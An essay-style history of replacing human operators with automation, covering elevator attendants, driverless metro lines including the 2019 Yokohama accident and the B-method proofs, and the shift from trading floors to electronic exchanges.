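In May 1950 Joshua Shirley, a construction supervisor at Otis, applied for a patent on a different compromise. He thought elevators without operators were impractical in busy office buildings, but he saw that an operator in the car took up space that passengers could use. He proposed putting a television camera and a two-way speaker in each car and seating the operators at a console, preferably on the first floor. They would ask passengers where they were going, press the buttons and send the cars off. Companies that run driverless taxis also have remote staff, but Shirley's operators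 would have handled every trip. He received his patent in July 1952. When The Philadelphia Inquirer reported the idea that December, elevator operators told the paper they expected to keep their jobs for many years. At about the same time, Otis introduced Autotronic, which needed no operator in the car or at a console.

Owners who bought fully automatic elevators often put operators in them anyway. The New Yorker reported in 1954 (quoted in Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*) that operators would run most of the new automatic elevators until the owners were convinced that tenants would push the buttons themselves. The cars could do almost everything these operators did, so the main reason left for employing them was to reassure people.

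Westinghouse offered a cheaper way to provide it. In the summer of 1954 it equipped one of the ten automatic elevators in the new National Distillers Building in New York with "Phantom Voice", a set of recordings that a tape player in the machine room sent to a loudspeaker in the car. The recorded voice asked passengers who forgot to choose a floor to press a button, and asked anyone holding a door to let go. If a mechanical fault occurred, it explained that a protective device had stopped the car and asked passengers to ring the alarm bell for the engineer. Otis followed in June 1955 with Elevoice, which kept its messages on a rotating drum and could also announce floors and department-store sales. The New Yorker expected owners to dismiss the operators and silence the voices once tenants were used to automatic elevators.

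### Public fear and the 1945 strike

Henn tells the popular version of this history. Engineers had a driverless elevator by 1900, but people stepped in, saw no operator and walked straight out, and the public took more than fifty years to accept it. In this version, a 1945 strike by New York's elevator operators changed owners' minds, after it kept one and a half million office workers from their jobs and cost $100 million in lost taxes. The industry then won passengers over with recorded voices, a red stop button, and advertisements showing children and grandmothers pressing the buttons.

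Gray's technical history makes it unlikely that fear caused the fifty-year delay, though some passengers certainly were afraid, and Gray is Henn's source for the people who walked out. The self-service elevator of 1900 was slow and served one call at a time. Owners installed it in private houses and small apartment buildings, which could live with these limits. Busy buildings needed micro-levelling, collective control and power doors that were safe without an attendant, and engineers were still improving the doors in the 1950s. Shirley had 35 years' experience of installing elevators when he judged automatic cars unsuited to office traffic. Owners had a financial motive to switch much sooner. In 1927 Otis estimated that the four operators needed to run two elevators day and night were paid a total of about $4,000 a year.

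Passengers' fear probably delayed the switch to self-service elevators by some years after 1950, when owners were paying operators to ride in cars that could run without them. It also influenced engineering, as manufacturers developed the talking elevator and promoted the pressure mat partly for nervous passengers.

The evidence about the strike is thinner. Henn gives no source for his two figures, which work out to about $67 in lost taxes per absent worker, and this looks high. The number of operators is a better test. Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction*, which retells a November 1963 news report, cites Thomas Shortman, president of the building workers' union, who put New York's elevator operators at 35,000 in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963. So the city still had tens of thousands of operators five years after the strike, and their number fell by an average of about 9 percent a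 year over the next thirteen years.

These round figures come from one man and include no count for 1945, so an earlier fall is possible. The strike may also have persuaded owners to order automatic cars that took years to arrive. But the steep decline began when manufacturers became able to supply self-service elevators for large buildings, which supports Gray's history more than the story about the strike.

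The Empire State Building still had 100 operators for its 74 elevators in November 1963, eighteen years after the strike. Its managers were about to install 58 automatic elevators for $2 million and expected to recover the money within five years by dismissing 65 operators, which implies a saving of at least $6,150 a year per post. Because machines could do nearly everything the operators had done, the owner's decision depended mostly on the wage (w in the break-even test).

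Shortman expected the elevator man to be "a thing of the past" in New York within a decade, and he was nearly right. In 2017, more than 50 buildings in the city, mostly Manhattan apartment buildings, were thought to still have operators. A few Japanese department stores also keep attendants, who mainly greet customers and announce sales.

### Watching passengers and answering their calls

Self-service elevators gave some passengers a new reason to be afraid. The 1963 report describes young women who would not board an empty car and waited until half a dozen people were inside. The police had no figures showing that crime had risen with automatic elevators, but some newer buildings put television cameras in the cars so that the doorman could watch passengers on screens in the lobby. Remote operation by television had come to nothing, so the cameras were used only for watching. One doorman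 described throwing out a man he had not recognised.

People also still answer when a car gets stuck, and in the United States the elevator safety code, ASME A17.1, requires it. States and cities adopt editions of the code at different times, and most of its rules apply only to new elevators and to certain alterations. Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Elevator Communication Devices* (2018) quotes the emergency-call rule from the 2016 edition:

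- The car must have a two-way link to a location with authorised staff who can take appropriate action.
- If nobody acknowledges a call within 45 seconds, the system must redirect it to another location, on or off the site.
- The call may not go to an automated answering system. Authorised staff must answer it.

According to the department, the person who answers must be able to identify the building and elevator without speaking to the passenger. If the telephone line fails, a light and a sound in the main lobby must signal the failure. The "appropriate action" may be only a call to the building's staff, an elevator mechanic or the emergency services, so the remaining human role is quite narrow.

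The 2019 edition widened the requirement. According to *Eyes and Ears*, by Mann and Linde, staff must now be able to communicate with passengers who cannot speak or hear, tell them that help is on the way, and see video of the inside of the car. Mann and Linde work for two companies that sell emergency systems for elevators. In the system their companies developed, staff send written messages to a screen, and the passenger answers yes or no with the door-open and door-close buttons. Video also helps staff distinguish an accidental call from one made by a passenger who has collapsed. Mann and Linde report that monitoring stations receive up to 1,000 false calls a day, but they have an interest in making the work look hard to do in-house.

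The American National Standards Institute's *ASME A17.1-2025* summarizes recent editions of the elevator code. It lists cybersecurity and remote interaction with elevators among the additions for 2022, and radio coverage for emergency responders, buffers and earthquake requirements for 2025. None of the changes it lists for 2019, 2022 or 2025 lifts the ban on automated answering. The ban very probably still stands, though the summary may omit smaller amendments.

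The rule is strict, considering that most callers are in no danger and would lose little if software took the call and passed it to a mechanic. It matters more for the occasional caller who is ill, or who can smell smoke and cannot explain where the car is. It also gives every trapped passenger someone to talk to, a role the elevator operator used to fill.

One call centre can serve many elevators, which is much cheaper than putting a person in each car but more exposed to common-cause failure, where one fault disables many units at once. A citywide power cut could trap people in hundreds of cars within a minute, and all of them might press the button. When elevators had operators, each of these cars would have had its own attendant. Mann and Linde advise owners to ask what happens to simultaneous calls on a shared line, and whether every part of the network has the four hours of battery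 power that the revised code calls for.

### The attendants in five New York subway stations

Attendants still work in the elevators at five deep subway stations in upper Manhattan, although the elevators can run without them. Three of them are on the A line, at 168th, 181st and 190th Streets, and the 1 line has the other two, at 181st and 191st Streets. The deepest is about 180 feet below ground. The subway automated these elevators in the 1970s but kept the operators, and the post became a job for cleaners and maintenance workers whose injuries had made their old work too hard.

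Until January 2004 each elevator ran only when an operator was in it. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway, then cut 22 posts, kept one full-time attendant at each station and let all the elevators run at all times. It expected to save $1.15 million a year, or about $52,000 a post. In 2007 it proposed removing the remaining attendants but gave up after residents and politicians objected. It announced the same plan in October 2018 but dropped it when the union protested.

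The MTA revived the plan in June 2023. It intended to move about two dozen attendants to cleaning jobs in July, according to Elevator World's *NYC MTA Plans To Reassign Elevator Operators at Deep Manhattan Stations* (2023). The labour newspaper The Chief put the number of posts at 19 in *Judge pauses MTA plan to remove elevator operators*, and the union later put it at 27.

The MTA argued that new elevators with better security and communications had made the attendants unnecessary. According to MTA's *Elevator replacements*, its replacement projects include new cameras, new fire alarms and remote monitoring equipment that helps staff respond when an elevator goes out of service. The agency could also point to almost twenty years in which most of these elevators had run with nobody at the controls.

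TWU Local 100 (2023), the subway workers' union, sued. It argued that riders would feel less safe, that disabled riders would find the stations harder to use, and that the change would hurt the attendants, many of whom have disabilities that make cleaning difficult. A member of Congress and three state and city politicians joined the suit. During the 2007 dispute, supporters had also cited an attendant at 181st Street who helped save a passenger with stab wounds.

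The safety argument for attendants applies even when the elevator works, because riders want somebody nearby when they are 15 to 20 storeys underground, as they might on an empty platform. San Francisco's BART system had attendants in elevators at its Market Street stations in 2022 for similar reasons, to keep passengers safe and the cars clean. A camera may meet part of this need, but someone watching a screen cannot treat a wound. Keeping attendants to preserve their jobs is a separate argument. Crootof and colleagues call this the "warm body" role, and the MTA could answer the argument by finding these workers other suitable posts.

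The union's claim that elevators are the only way in and out is wrong for at least one station, 190th Street, where a passage leads through the hillside to Bennett Avenue. The passage kept the station open when the MTA closed the elevators for replacement in 2020. The elevators there also stop at a mezzanine above the platforms, so a wheelchair user could not reach a train by elevator even with an attendant's help. The MTA announced in 2025 that it would add elevators to the platforms.

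On July 14, 2023, two days before the planned removal, Justice Adam Silvera ordered the MTA to keep the attendants until a court had heard the case, TWU Local 100 reported. On August 4, in a ruling quoted in Elevator World's *Judge Keeps NY Elevator Operators in Place With Order* (2023), Justice J. Machelle Sweeting found that removing the attendants amounted to closing a means of access to the stations, so state law required the MTA to hold public hearings first. She scheduled court hearings on whether the plan would also breach the city's Human Rights Law by withdrawing a service from disabled riders.

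Her reasoning is debatable, because the elevators would have kept running. She also did not have to decide whether they were safe without attendants. The union saw the hearings as an obstacle for the MTA. Robert Kelley, one of the union's vice presidents, predicted that the MTA would have to defend a service cut to angry riders while raising fares, TWU Local 100 reported.

The attendants appear to be still at work in 2026, and it is unclear whether the MTA ever held the hearings. Disabled riders have separately complained that too many elevators are out of order. Advocates sued over this in 2017, arguing that the system had at least 25 elevator outages a day, typically lasting about four hours. The MTA settled the suit in July 2026, agreeing to keep availability above 95 percent and to announce outages in advance (Khalifeh, 2026, *MTA settles suit to make subway elevators more reliable*).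 The MTA's chair, Janno Lieber, now puts monthly availability at 97 to 98 percent.

An elevator that works 97 percent of the time is out of service for about 22 hours a month. At that rate, the three elevators at 190th Street would all be out at once for only about 14 minutes a year if their faults were independent. The true figure is probably higher, because a single power failure would stop all three, and an attendant could not restart them.

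## Driverless metro lines

Like an elevator, a metro train can stop almost anywhere on its route without putting anyone in immediate danger. It also has a track to itself, so the system has to control little more than its speed, direction and doors. Since 1981, cities have opened more than a hundred lines whose trains need no staff on board, even when something goes wrong.

### The grades of automation

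The international standard IEC 62267 grades metro lines by how much the staff on the train still do. The table follows the *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* by the International Association of Public Transport (UITP) and takes its examples from Shinde and Marinov's *Examining the Impact of Metro Expansion and Automation on Driver Resources*.

| Grade | Starts and stops the train | Closes the doors | Deals with a disruption | Example |
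|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Tyne and Wear Metro |
| GoA2 | System | Driver | Driver | Paris Line 3 |
| GoA3 | System | Attendant on the train | Attendant on the train | Docklands Light Railway, London |
| GoA4 | System | System | System | Dubai Metro |

Even at GoA1, an automatic system brakes a train that passes a red signal or goes too fast. At GoA2 the train also drives itself between stations, while the driver closes the doors and otherwise mostly watches. The driver's job is then much like that of Bainbridge's plant operator and has the same drawback. Brodeo (2016), in *Automation in urban public transportation*, a presentation on the lines of the Paris operator RATP, warns that maintaining the skills drivers need for rare breakdowns is a major challenge. Brodeo adds that blurring the responsibilities of driver and automatic pilot "can prove to be disastrous".

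Only Grade of Automation 4 (GoA4) removes the driver's role entirely. A GoA3 train has no driver in a cab, but an attendant on board takes over when equipment fails. People may still handle some disruptions at GoA4, but the response must not depend on anyone already being on the train.

This condition is hard to meet because drivers do much more than drive. Shinde and Marinov, drawing on earlier research by Karvonen and colleagues, mention resetting an emergency handle that a passenger has pulled, dealing with a faulty door, reporting trespassers on the track and leading passengers out after an accident. Before a line can run at GoA4, its designers have to find another way to do each of these tasks.

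### How a train runs without a driver

Safety depends mainly on automatic train protection, which stops the train unless it has permission to move. Most GoA4 lines now use a radio version called communications-based train control.

1. Each train sends its position by radio to a computer that controls one zone of the line.
2. The zone computer sends back a limit, a point ahead that the train must not pass. If there is another train in front, the limit lies behind it.
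3. A computer on the train calculates the highest speed from which the train could still stop before the limit.
4. If the train goes faster than that, the computer applies the emergency brake.

A train that can always brake with a deceleration of *a* m/s² can stop within *d* metres from a speed of √(2*ad*) metres per second. If *a* is 1 and the train must stop within 250 metres, it may travel at about 22 metres per second, or 80 km/h. If it must stop within 100 metres, it may travel at about 51 km/h. Real systems allow lower speeds, to leave a margin for slippery track, equipment delays and errors in the measured position.

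A separate system, automatic train operation, drives the train. It accelerates, coasts and stops at the right point in each station, but only within the limits set by the protection system. An ordinary driving mistake should therefore cause nothing worse than an emergency stop.

Drivers also look out for people on the track, most of whom get there from a platform. At the end of 2018, UITP found platform doors at 77 percent of the stations on fully automated lines. Most of the others had detectors that let the system stop the trains when somebody was on the track. Platform doors open with the train's doors, and only when the train has stopped in the right place.

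Staff in a control centre watch the line on screens, talk to passengers over intercoms and can restart some trains remotely. If that fails, someone has to go to the train to repair it, drive it by hand or walk the passengers out. The people in these remaining roles know less about what is happening than a driver would. In 2021 an earthquake near Tokyo derailed a driverless train with rubber tyres. About ten minutes later, the dispatcher turned the power back on to move the train to a nearby station by remote control. This caused an electrical fault, and sparks and smoke came from under the floor. A driver on board would probably have realised that the train had left its track.

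A stopped train is not always safe. In a tunnel fire, it is usually better for a train to reach the next station than to stop at once, and passengers who climb out of a stopped train by themselves may walk onto live equipment. Control-centre staff therefore need to be able to override the default of stopping, much as firefighters can take control of an elevator.

### From Kobe to Riyadh

The first fully automated line opened in Kobe, Japan, in 1981. Lille, France, followed in 1983 and Vancouver in 1985. Most early lines used small trains. Paris built the first high-capacity one, Line 14. RATP proposed it in 1987 to relieve an overcrowded suburban railway, began construction in 1992 and opened it in 1998.

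The number of cities with a GoA4 line rose from 13 in 2000 to 60 by the end of 2023, according to UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025). The table combines data from that report, UITP's 2018 report and its web page *Automated metros*.

| End of year | Fully automated lines | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 62 | 1,007 km |
| 2018 | 64 | 1,026 km |
| 2020 | 80 | Over 1,350 km |
| 2023 | About 116 | 2,279 km |

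The 2023 line count is calculated from UITP's figure of 14 percent of the world's 831 metro lines. UITP has revised its series, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Fully automated lines made up 7 percent of total metro length in 2018 and 11 percent in 2023.

Railway Technology reported in 2018 that UITP expected over 2,300 km of driverless metro lines by 2025. The forecast was accurate. By 2023 the total was within about 20 km of that figure, and in 2025 Riyadh opened the last of six automated lines. Hilotin's *World's top 15 longest driverless Metros* gives their combined length as 176 km. The regional lengths for 2025 in RATP Dev's 2026 study, *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, add up to about 2,375 km.

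UITP's more ambitious 2018 report forecast another 2,000 km within five years, for a total of about 3,000 km by the end of 2023, and cities built only a little over 60 percent of that. China accounts for part of the shortfall. UITP expected it to have over 1,200 km of automated line by 2023, but RATP Dev, a subsidiary of the Paris operator, reports that it had about 1,000 km in 2025.

Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* cites a much lower count of 1,686 km of GoA4 line in 2023, from a study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger. By that count, the forecast of 2,300 km by 2025 was probably too high, because reaching it would have required more than 600 km of new line in two years. The two counts presumably define a metro differently.

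### Converting an existing line

Designing a new line for GoA4 is much easier than converting one that already carries passengers. According to UITP, as reported by International Railway Journal, a conversion requires new signalling, new or heavily modified trains, and doors or other protection along every platform. Nuremberg completed its conversion in 2009, and Paris completed the conversion of Line 1 in 2012.

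Line 1, opened in 1900, is the oldest and busiest metro line in Paris. RATP began a feasibility study in 2003. To automate the line, it had to replace all the signalling, adapt the platforms and deal with the gap between straight trains and the platform edge at curved stations. It did not want to close the line, so most of the work had to fit into three hours a night, alongside the usual maintenance.

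During the changeover, trains with and without drivers ran on the same track. The protection system had to handle both, but RATP could withdraw drivers gradually and compare the two kinds of train on the same line. Telephone companies could not do this at an exchange, where every subscriber changed over within minutes.

In 2018 UITP named seven cities that had confirmed further conversions, including Paris for Line 4, which now also runs without drivers. Madrid is converting its Line 6, according to Community of Metros' *Metro Automation*. But UITP expected conversions to supply less than 7 percent of the growth in automated lines over the decade to 2028. Converting a line in the middle of its life means throwing away signalling and trains that still work, so the best time to convert is when the old equipment is due for replacement anyway. More than 140 metro lines from the 1970s and 1980s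 were reaching that point, so UITP expected the conversion market to grow.

### Showing that a line is safe before it opens

A metro operator needs evidence of safety before it removes the driver, and it gets this mostly by analysing the design. Engineers list the ways the system could hurt someone, set a tolerable rate for each, and divide these rates among the components. On Line 14, according to Brodeo, RATP allocated safety criteria to every component.

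European railway standards grade safety functions by integrity level. At the highest level, SIL 4, the tolerable rate of dangerous failures for each function is between one per billion hours and one per hundred million hours. On a line where 50 trains each run for 20 hours a day, the trains accumulate 365,000 hours a year. At the stricter rate, one function would fail dangerously about once in 2,700 years. But a train depends on several such functions, and if it depended on ten, each failing at the looser rate, the line could expect a dangerous failure about every 27 years.

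Brodeo puts the error rate of a human operator at one per 1,000 hours, or one per 10,000 hours for a well-trained one, against less than one per billion hours for an automated system. This comparison overstates the advantage of automation. Brodeo does not derive the figures, and they measure different things, because most driver errors do no harm when automatic protection corrects them. But even if only one human error in 1,000 were dangerous, a well-trained driver would still cause a dangerous failure every ten million hours, which is ten times the maximum rate that SIL 4 allows.

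Operators also test trains without passengers. RATP began testing Line 14's automatic system in 1995, three years before the line opened. Such tests find many faults but cannot confirm rates this low, because the trains would have to run for far longer than any line has existed.

#### The B method

Software needs a different kind of evidence because it does not wear out. A flaw is there from the start and, like the one in AT&T's switches, can go unnoticed in every test until certain conditions trigger it. Line 14's developers used the B method, introduced in the late 1980s, to prove mathematically that the safety software met its specification.

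The method begins with an abstract model that describes the state of the system, the operations that change it and an invariant, a statement that must always be true. In a simplified example, a track is divided into blocks, the invariant is that no block contains more than one train, and an operation moves a train into the next block. The developer has to prove that if the invariant was true before the operation, it is still true afterwards. The proof is easy if the operation requires the next block to be empty. Without this condition, a train could enter an occupied block, so no proof exists and the developer discovers the error without having to run a test.

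The developer then adds detail to the model in steps, proving at each step that the new version still satisfies the previous one. When the model is concrete enough, a program translates it into ordinary code. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* describes how engineers at Siemens used this process to produce metro software certified at SIL 4.

Line 14's safety software was written in about 110,000 lines of B, which were translated into about 86,000 lines of the programming language Ada. It required about 29,000 proofs. Testing after the proofs were complete found no bugs in the proved software, nor did the first years of service, and the software was still at version 1.0 more than ten years after the line opened. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) attributes the line's continued safety after its recent extension to software developed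 with B. CLEARSY has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells the tool for the B method, but an accident caused by the software in the past 25 years would have been very hard to hide.

A proof can still be wrong if it relies on a faulty rule of inference. Developers complete the proofs using general rules that experts had checked by hand. In *Scalability of Formal Methods*, David, a contributor to a system safety mailing list, notes that later automated checks found errors in 20 of the 274 rules examined. Apparently none of these errors led to a false proof on Line 14.

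A proof also assumes that the computer executes the code correctly. Line 14 uses a coded processor, which attaches a check code to each value so that a hardware fault produces an invalid result. The system can then stop the train.

The most important limit is the specification, which can omit a hazard even when the software satisfies it perfectly. Tests and proofs offer little protection against a danger that nobody has thought of, such as the one that injured 17 people in Yokohama.

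### Osaka in 1993 and Yokohama in 2019

Japan has had two serious accidents on driverless lines, both at a terminus and both involving small trains on rubber tyres. In October 1993 a train on Osaka's New Tram failed to stop and ran into the buffers, injuring more than 200 passengers, according to The Japan Times (2019).

Yokohama's Seaside Line opened in 1989 and began running trains without staff in 1994, according to *Accident investigation of an automated guideway transit running in reverse* (Ishida and Yamamoto, 2022). It then had no accident for 25 years. At 8:15 p.m. on 1 June 2019, a train carrying 25 passengers left the Shin-Sugita terminus in the wrong direction, travelled about 24 metres and hit the buffers at 25 km/h. The buffers were designed for impacts at 10 km/h, so the train had about six times the energy they could absorb. The collision injured 17 people, 12 of them seriously.

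#### What went wrong

The cause was one broken wire. On these trains, a voltage on one wire signaled outbound travel, and a voltage on another signaled inbound travel. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) describes how the outbound wire rubbed against a steel part of the car body until its insulation wore through and it broke. The motor controller was designed to keep the last direction in memory if neither wire had a voltage, which hid the fault for most of an hour.

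1. The wire broke between two stations while the train was running outbound. Both wires were now dead, so the controller kept the last direction, which happened to be the right one.
2. On the way back, the inbound wire worked and the train ran normally.
3. At Shin-Sugita, the station equipment sent the command to switch to outbound. The outbound wire was dead, so the controller kept the last direction, inbound.
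4. The train reported that it had switched successfully. The report was based on a different cable, the one that selects which end of the train is the front, and that cable was working.
5. The station equipment sent the command to depart, and the motors drove the train towards the buffers.

The protection system was designed to detect backward movement, but it got the direction from the same outbound wire and did not detect this movement. The emergency brake came on only as the train hit the buffers, eight seconds after it started moving.

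This was a common-cause failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the motors have a one in 10,000 chance of running the wrong way during a year and the detector has a one in 10,000 chance of missing it. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an accident is one in 100 million. If one wire can cause both, the chance is about one in 10,000.

The controller's memory was a feature of staffed trains. Ishida and Yamamoto, a member and a former member of the safety board, explain that it also let a train move back if it had stopped a little too far along a platform. The memory was a small risk on a staffed train, because a driver who feels the train move the wrong way will brake. Even a driver who took five seconds to react at Shin-Sugita would probably have stopped the train short of the buffers.

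When the new trains were designed, it seems nobody listed noticing which way the train was moving as one of the driver's tasks, so nobody assigned it to a machine. The board found that the designers paid too little attention to the differences between staffed and unstaffed trains. It also found that the operator, the vehicle manufacturer and the device manufacturer had not made clear who was responsible for checking that the parts worked together. The trains had entered service in 2011, so the line's good record with its older trains was not evidence about this hazard.

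#### Putting drivers back and taking them off again

Service resumed on 4 June with a driver on every train. The operator could do this within three days because the trains still had driving desks and it could find people to use them. AT&T had no such option in 1990. The Japan Times reported that the manual service was running about 60 percent of the line's usual trains, and that they accelerated more slowly.

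The operator made several changes before it took the drivers off again.

- The motors now run only if exactly one of the two direction wires has a voltage.
- A train cannot depart unless the wire for its direction is live, and it reports its direction from the same wires that control the motors.
- If the wheels turn while both wires are dead, the protection system applies the emergency brake.
- Staff checked the wiring on every train of this type and added protection, and the operator carried out a new hazard analysis of the whole automatic system.

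The transport ministry set up a panel of experts and operators. The panel's interim report (MLIT, 2019) endorsed the changes in July because a railway research institute had judged them effective and other operators already used similar measures. On the other driverless lines, a broken wire would have kept the train from moving. The operators of those lines had increased their monitoring of departures from terminus stations after the accident, but according to the summary of the panel's last meeting (MLIT, 2019), they could now end the extra monitoring.

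Ministry staff attended two rounds of night tests on the Yokohama line, the second of which ended early on 31 August. By then, the drivers had been back for almost three months. They could leave because engineers had found the cause, removed it and tested the result. If the cause had still been unknown, the operator could hardly have argued that the trains were safe without drivers.

The rescue was quick because the train had crashed in a station. Staff boarded it after three minutes, an ambulance crew arrived after 15, and the last injured passenger was out after 41. But there were too few staff to record who had gone to hospital, and the operator has since printed cards for injured passengers so they can get in touch later. Help would have taken longer to reach a train stopped between stations.

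In 2018 Railway Technology wrote that no city with an automated line had gone back to a conventional one. Yokohama went back to conventional running for one summer, then resumed automatic running as soon as it could.

### Effects on cost, punctuality and staff

Most of the published figures on driverless lines come from operators, suppliers or their associations, all of whom have an interest in the result.

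Driverless operation saves money because it needs fewer staff, uses less energy and wears out brakes and motors more slowly, but the operator has to maintain more equipment. Brodeo expected Line 1's conversion to pay for itself within 15 years. UITP estimated that conversions in general would do so within a decade if the operator did the work when the old equipment reached the end of its life. A Siemens manager quoted by RATP Dev puts energy savings at 15 to 20 percent, but much of this comes from smoother driving, which a GoA2 line can also achieve with a driver in the cab.

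The same problem affects the safety figures. Brodeo reports no accidents on the automated lines in Paris and gives much of the credit to platform doors, which would also protect passengers on a line with drivers. An operator that installs doors and keeps its drivers may get most of the safety benefit. The case for GoA4 then depends largely on wages and on how flexibly the line can run.

That flexibility lets an operator add trains at the end of a concert without having to find drivers for them. Line 1 ran a train every 100 seconds all day while a parallel suburban line was closed for summer works. Railway Technology reports punctuality of 98.7 percent for Copenhagen and over 99 percent for Dubai. Both are new systems designed for automation, so these figures do not show how much of the punctuality is due to running without drivers. A before-and-after comparison on a converted line would be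 better evidence, though the new signalling would account for part of any improvement.

RATP Dev argues that automation changes jobs more than it removes them, with new work in maintenance, control centres, cybersecurity and passenger assistance. Those jobs may well exist, but a driver isn't automatically qualified to maintain signalling software. Shinde and Marinov think drivers' jobs may change or disappear. For the West Midlands Metro in England, they recommend starting with partial automation, partly to allow time for retraining. RATP Dev also advises operators to involve staff early and tell them what their future roles will be.

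Workers who oppose the removal of drivers can make much the same arguments as New York's elevator attendants, about jobs and about emergencies. An operator can answer the first by retraining drivers or waiting for them to retire. The second is harder to answer, because somebody may have to help passengers out by hand after an accident, and Shinde and Marinov cite research that treats this as work technology cannot take over. The operator can reply that station staff will reach the train, as they did in Yokohama, and that trains free of driver error will need rescuing less often. This reply is convincing for a line with many staffed stations but much weaker for one with long tunnels and few staff at night.

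Passengers seem to have accepted driverless trains more easily than driverless elevators. Brodeo reports a 98 percent satisfaction rate in Paris. But RATP Dev recommends visible staff in some places when a new line opens, and an American consultant it interviewed thinks people in the United States may feel unsafe without them. Staff who are there to reassure passengers can work anywhere on the line, including the platforms.

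### The Docklands Light Railway

The Docklands Light Railway in London has automatic trains, but each carries an attendant who closes the doors, helps passengers and drives the train if the equipment fails. In 2018, UITP listed the railway among the confirmed conversions to full automation. Several years later, Shinde and Marinov still used it as their example of GoA3.

Docklands trains still have attendants partly because the stations have no platform doors, so somebody has to check that it is safe for the train to leave. Another reason is that most of the stations have no staff, so the attendant may be the only employee a passenger meets. The attendant can also check tickets, give directions and help a passenger who is ill.

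This changes the break-even test. In the earlier example of a machine that fails once in ten years, a fallback who cost $50,000 a year was worth keeping only if each failure would cost more than $750,000. If an attendant on the same pay does $35,000 worth of other useful work a year, the fallback costs only $15,000 a year, and the threshold falls to about $313,000. A driver shut in a cab can do little other useful work, so it can make sense to abolish the driver's post and keep an attendant.

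The disadvantage of using attendants is that trains cannot leave without them. RATP Dev lists not depending on driver availability among the main reasons GoA4 lines are more reliable. On the Docklands line, a strike or widespread illness among attendants can still stop trains that can drive themselves.

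## Trading floors and electronic exchanges

Attendants on Docklands trains keep their jobs partly by doing other useful work. Similarly, people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) have kept theirs by doing things for clients that the exchange's computers cannot do or that its rules reserve for them. Most other exchanges have closed their floors. In 2020 the pandemic emptied the NYSE floor for two months while electronic trading continued, and economists used that period to measure what the people there had contributed.

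### What people did on the floor

According to the NYSE's own history, when continuous trading began in the 1870s, each stock had a fixed place on the floor, called a trading post. Brokers left their seats and walked about, dealing directly with one another.

- Finding a counterparty. A broker with shares to sell went to the post and looked for somebody who wanted them. With a large order, a good broker asked around quietly, because news of a big seller pushes the price down before the sale is complete.
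- Setting a price. In open outcry, traders call out the prices at which they will buy or sell, and anyone within earshot can accept. If one broker bids $20.00, another asks $20.10 and neither finds a taker, one of them has to improve the price or wait.
- Supplying liquidity under stress. A market is liquid if people can trade quickly without moving the price much. On the NYSE, a dealer called a specialist oversaw trading in each stock and was supposed to buy or sell on the firm's own account when the other side was missing.
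- Settling disputes. Two traders who had shouted a deal across a crowded room sometimes wrote down different prices or quantities. Clerks compared the records, and officials on the floor ruled on cases the traders could not settle.

These people became a fallback in New York when computers took over ordinary trading and left them the opening, the close and the moments when trading in a stock broke down. Before that, there was no automatic system for them to back up.

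### How an electronic order book matches orders

An electronic exchange keeps a list of unfilled orders, called the order book, and matches the orders with the best prices first. Among orders at the same price, the earliest trades first. Suppose five orders for one stock have arrived, and no buyer has offered as much as any seller wants.

| Order | Time | Side | Shares | Limit price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
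| A | 10:00:01 | Sell | 300 | $20.03 |
| B | 10:00:02 | Sell | 200 | $20.02 |
| C | 10:00:04 | Sell | 400 | $20.02 |
| D | 10:00:05 | Buy | 500 | $20.00 |
| E | 10:00:07 | Buy | 100 | $20.01 |

At 10:00:09 a sixth order, F, arrives to buy 700 shares at up to $20.03.

1. B and C are the cheapest sellers, and B came first, so F buys B's 200 shares at $20.02.
2. F buys C's 400 shares, also at $20.02.
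3. F still wants 100 shares and buys them from A at $20.03. A has 200 left to sell.

F pays $14,015 in all, or a little over $20.02 a share. If F had set its limit at $20.02, it would have bought only 600 shares, and its order for the last 100 would have waited in the book as the best bid.

The book finds counterparties, produces a price and keeps one record of every trade, so traders have little to argue about except orders sent by mistake. It cannot supply liquidity of its own. After F's purchase the only seller left is A, with 200 shares. If a buyer now wanted 5,000 at any price, the computer would sell A's 200 and then fill the rest from whatever sell orders came next, even one at $1,000. An electronic market depends on firms choosing to keep orders in the book, and most of those firms now also use computers. In the sample of Euronext stocks in *Do designated market makers provide liquidity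 during downward extreme price movements?* (2026), high-frequency traders, whose programs can post and withdraw orders in a fraction of a second, accounted for roughly 80 percent of the money traded.

### From Toronto to Chicago

The Toronto Stock Exchange introduced its Computer Assisted Trading System (CATS) in 1977, at first for thinly traded stocks. The exchange ran the computers and the floor side by side for twenty years, then closed the floor in April 1997. By then there was little reason to doubt that the computers worked. The most likely reason for closing the floor was cost, since the exchange and its members were paying for two ways of doing the same job.

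Competition emptied London's floor much faster. In October 1986 the London Stock Exchange abolished fixed commissions and opened its member firms to outside owners. These reforms, known as the Big Bang, were meant partly to win back business from New York. The exchange also began showing dealers' prices on screens, so dealers could see every price from their offices and trade by telephone. Within months hardly anyone came to the floor. Dealers still did the same work, but from their desks, and no computer matched their orders. London introduced an electronic order book only in 1997, for its largest stocks.

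The clearest case of competition between a trading floor and an electronic exchange involved futures on German government bonds, which are contracts to buy or sell the bonds later at a price agreed now. In early 1997 most of this trading took place by open outcry on the floor of the London International Financial Futures Exchange (LIFFE). The Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB), an electronic exchange in Frankfurt, offered the same contract at lower cost and let traders abroad connect their own terminals. DTB had more than half the business by the end of 1997 and almost all of it by the middle of 1998.

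The speed makes sense because traders want to be where other traders are. In a simple model with invented numbers, a trade costs the exchange's fee plus a penalty for thin trading, which grows as the exchange's share of the business shrinks. Let *s* be the floor's share, and let a trade cost 1 + 2(1 − *s*) on the floor and 0.5 + 2*s* on the screen. While the floor has 70 percent of the business, a trade costs 1.60 there and 1.90 on the screen, so nobody has a reason to leave, even though the screen's fee is half the floor's. At 60 percent, the floor costs 1.80 and the screen 1.70. The screen becomes cheaper once the floor's share falls below 62.5 percent, and each trader who leaves after that makes the floor more expensive for the rest. LIFFE soon built its own electronic system and had cleared its floor by the end of 2000.

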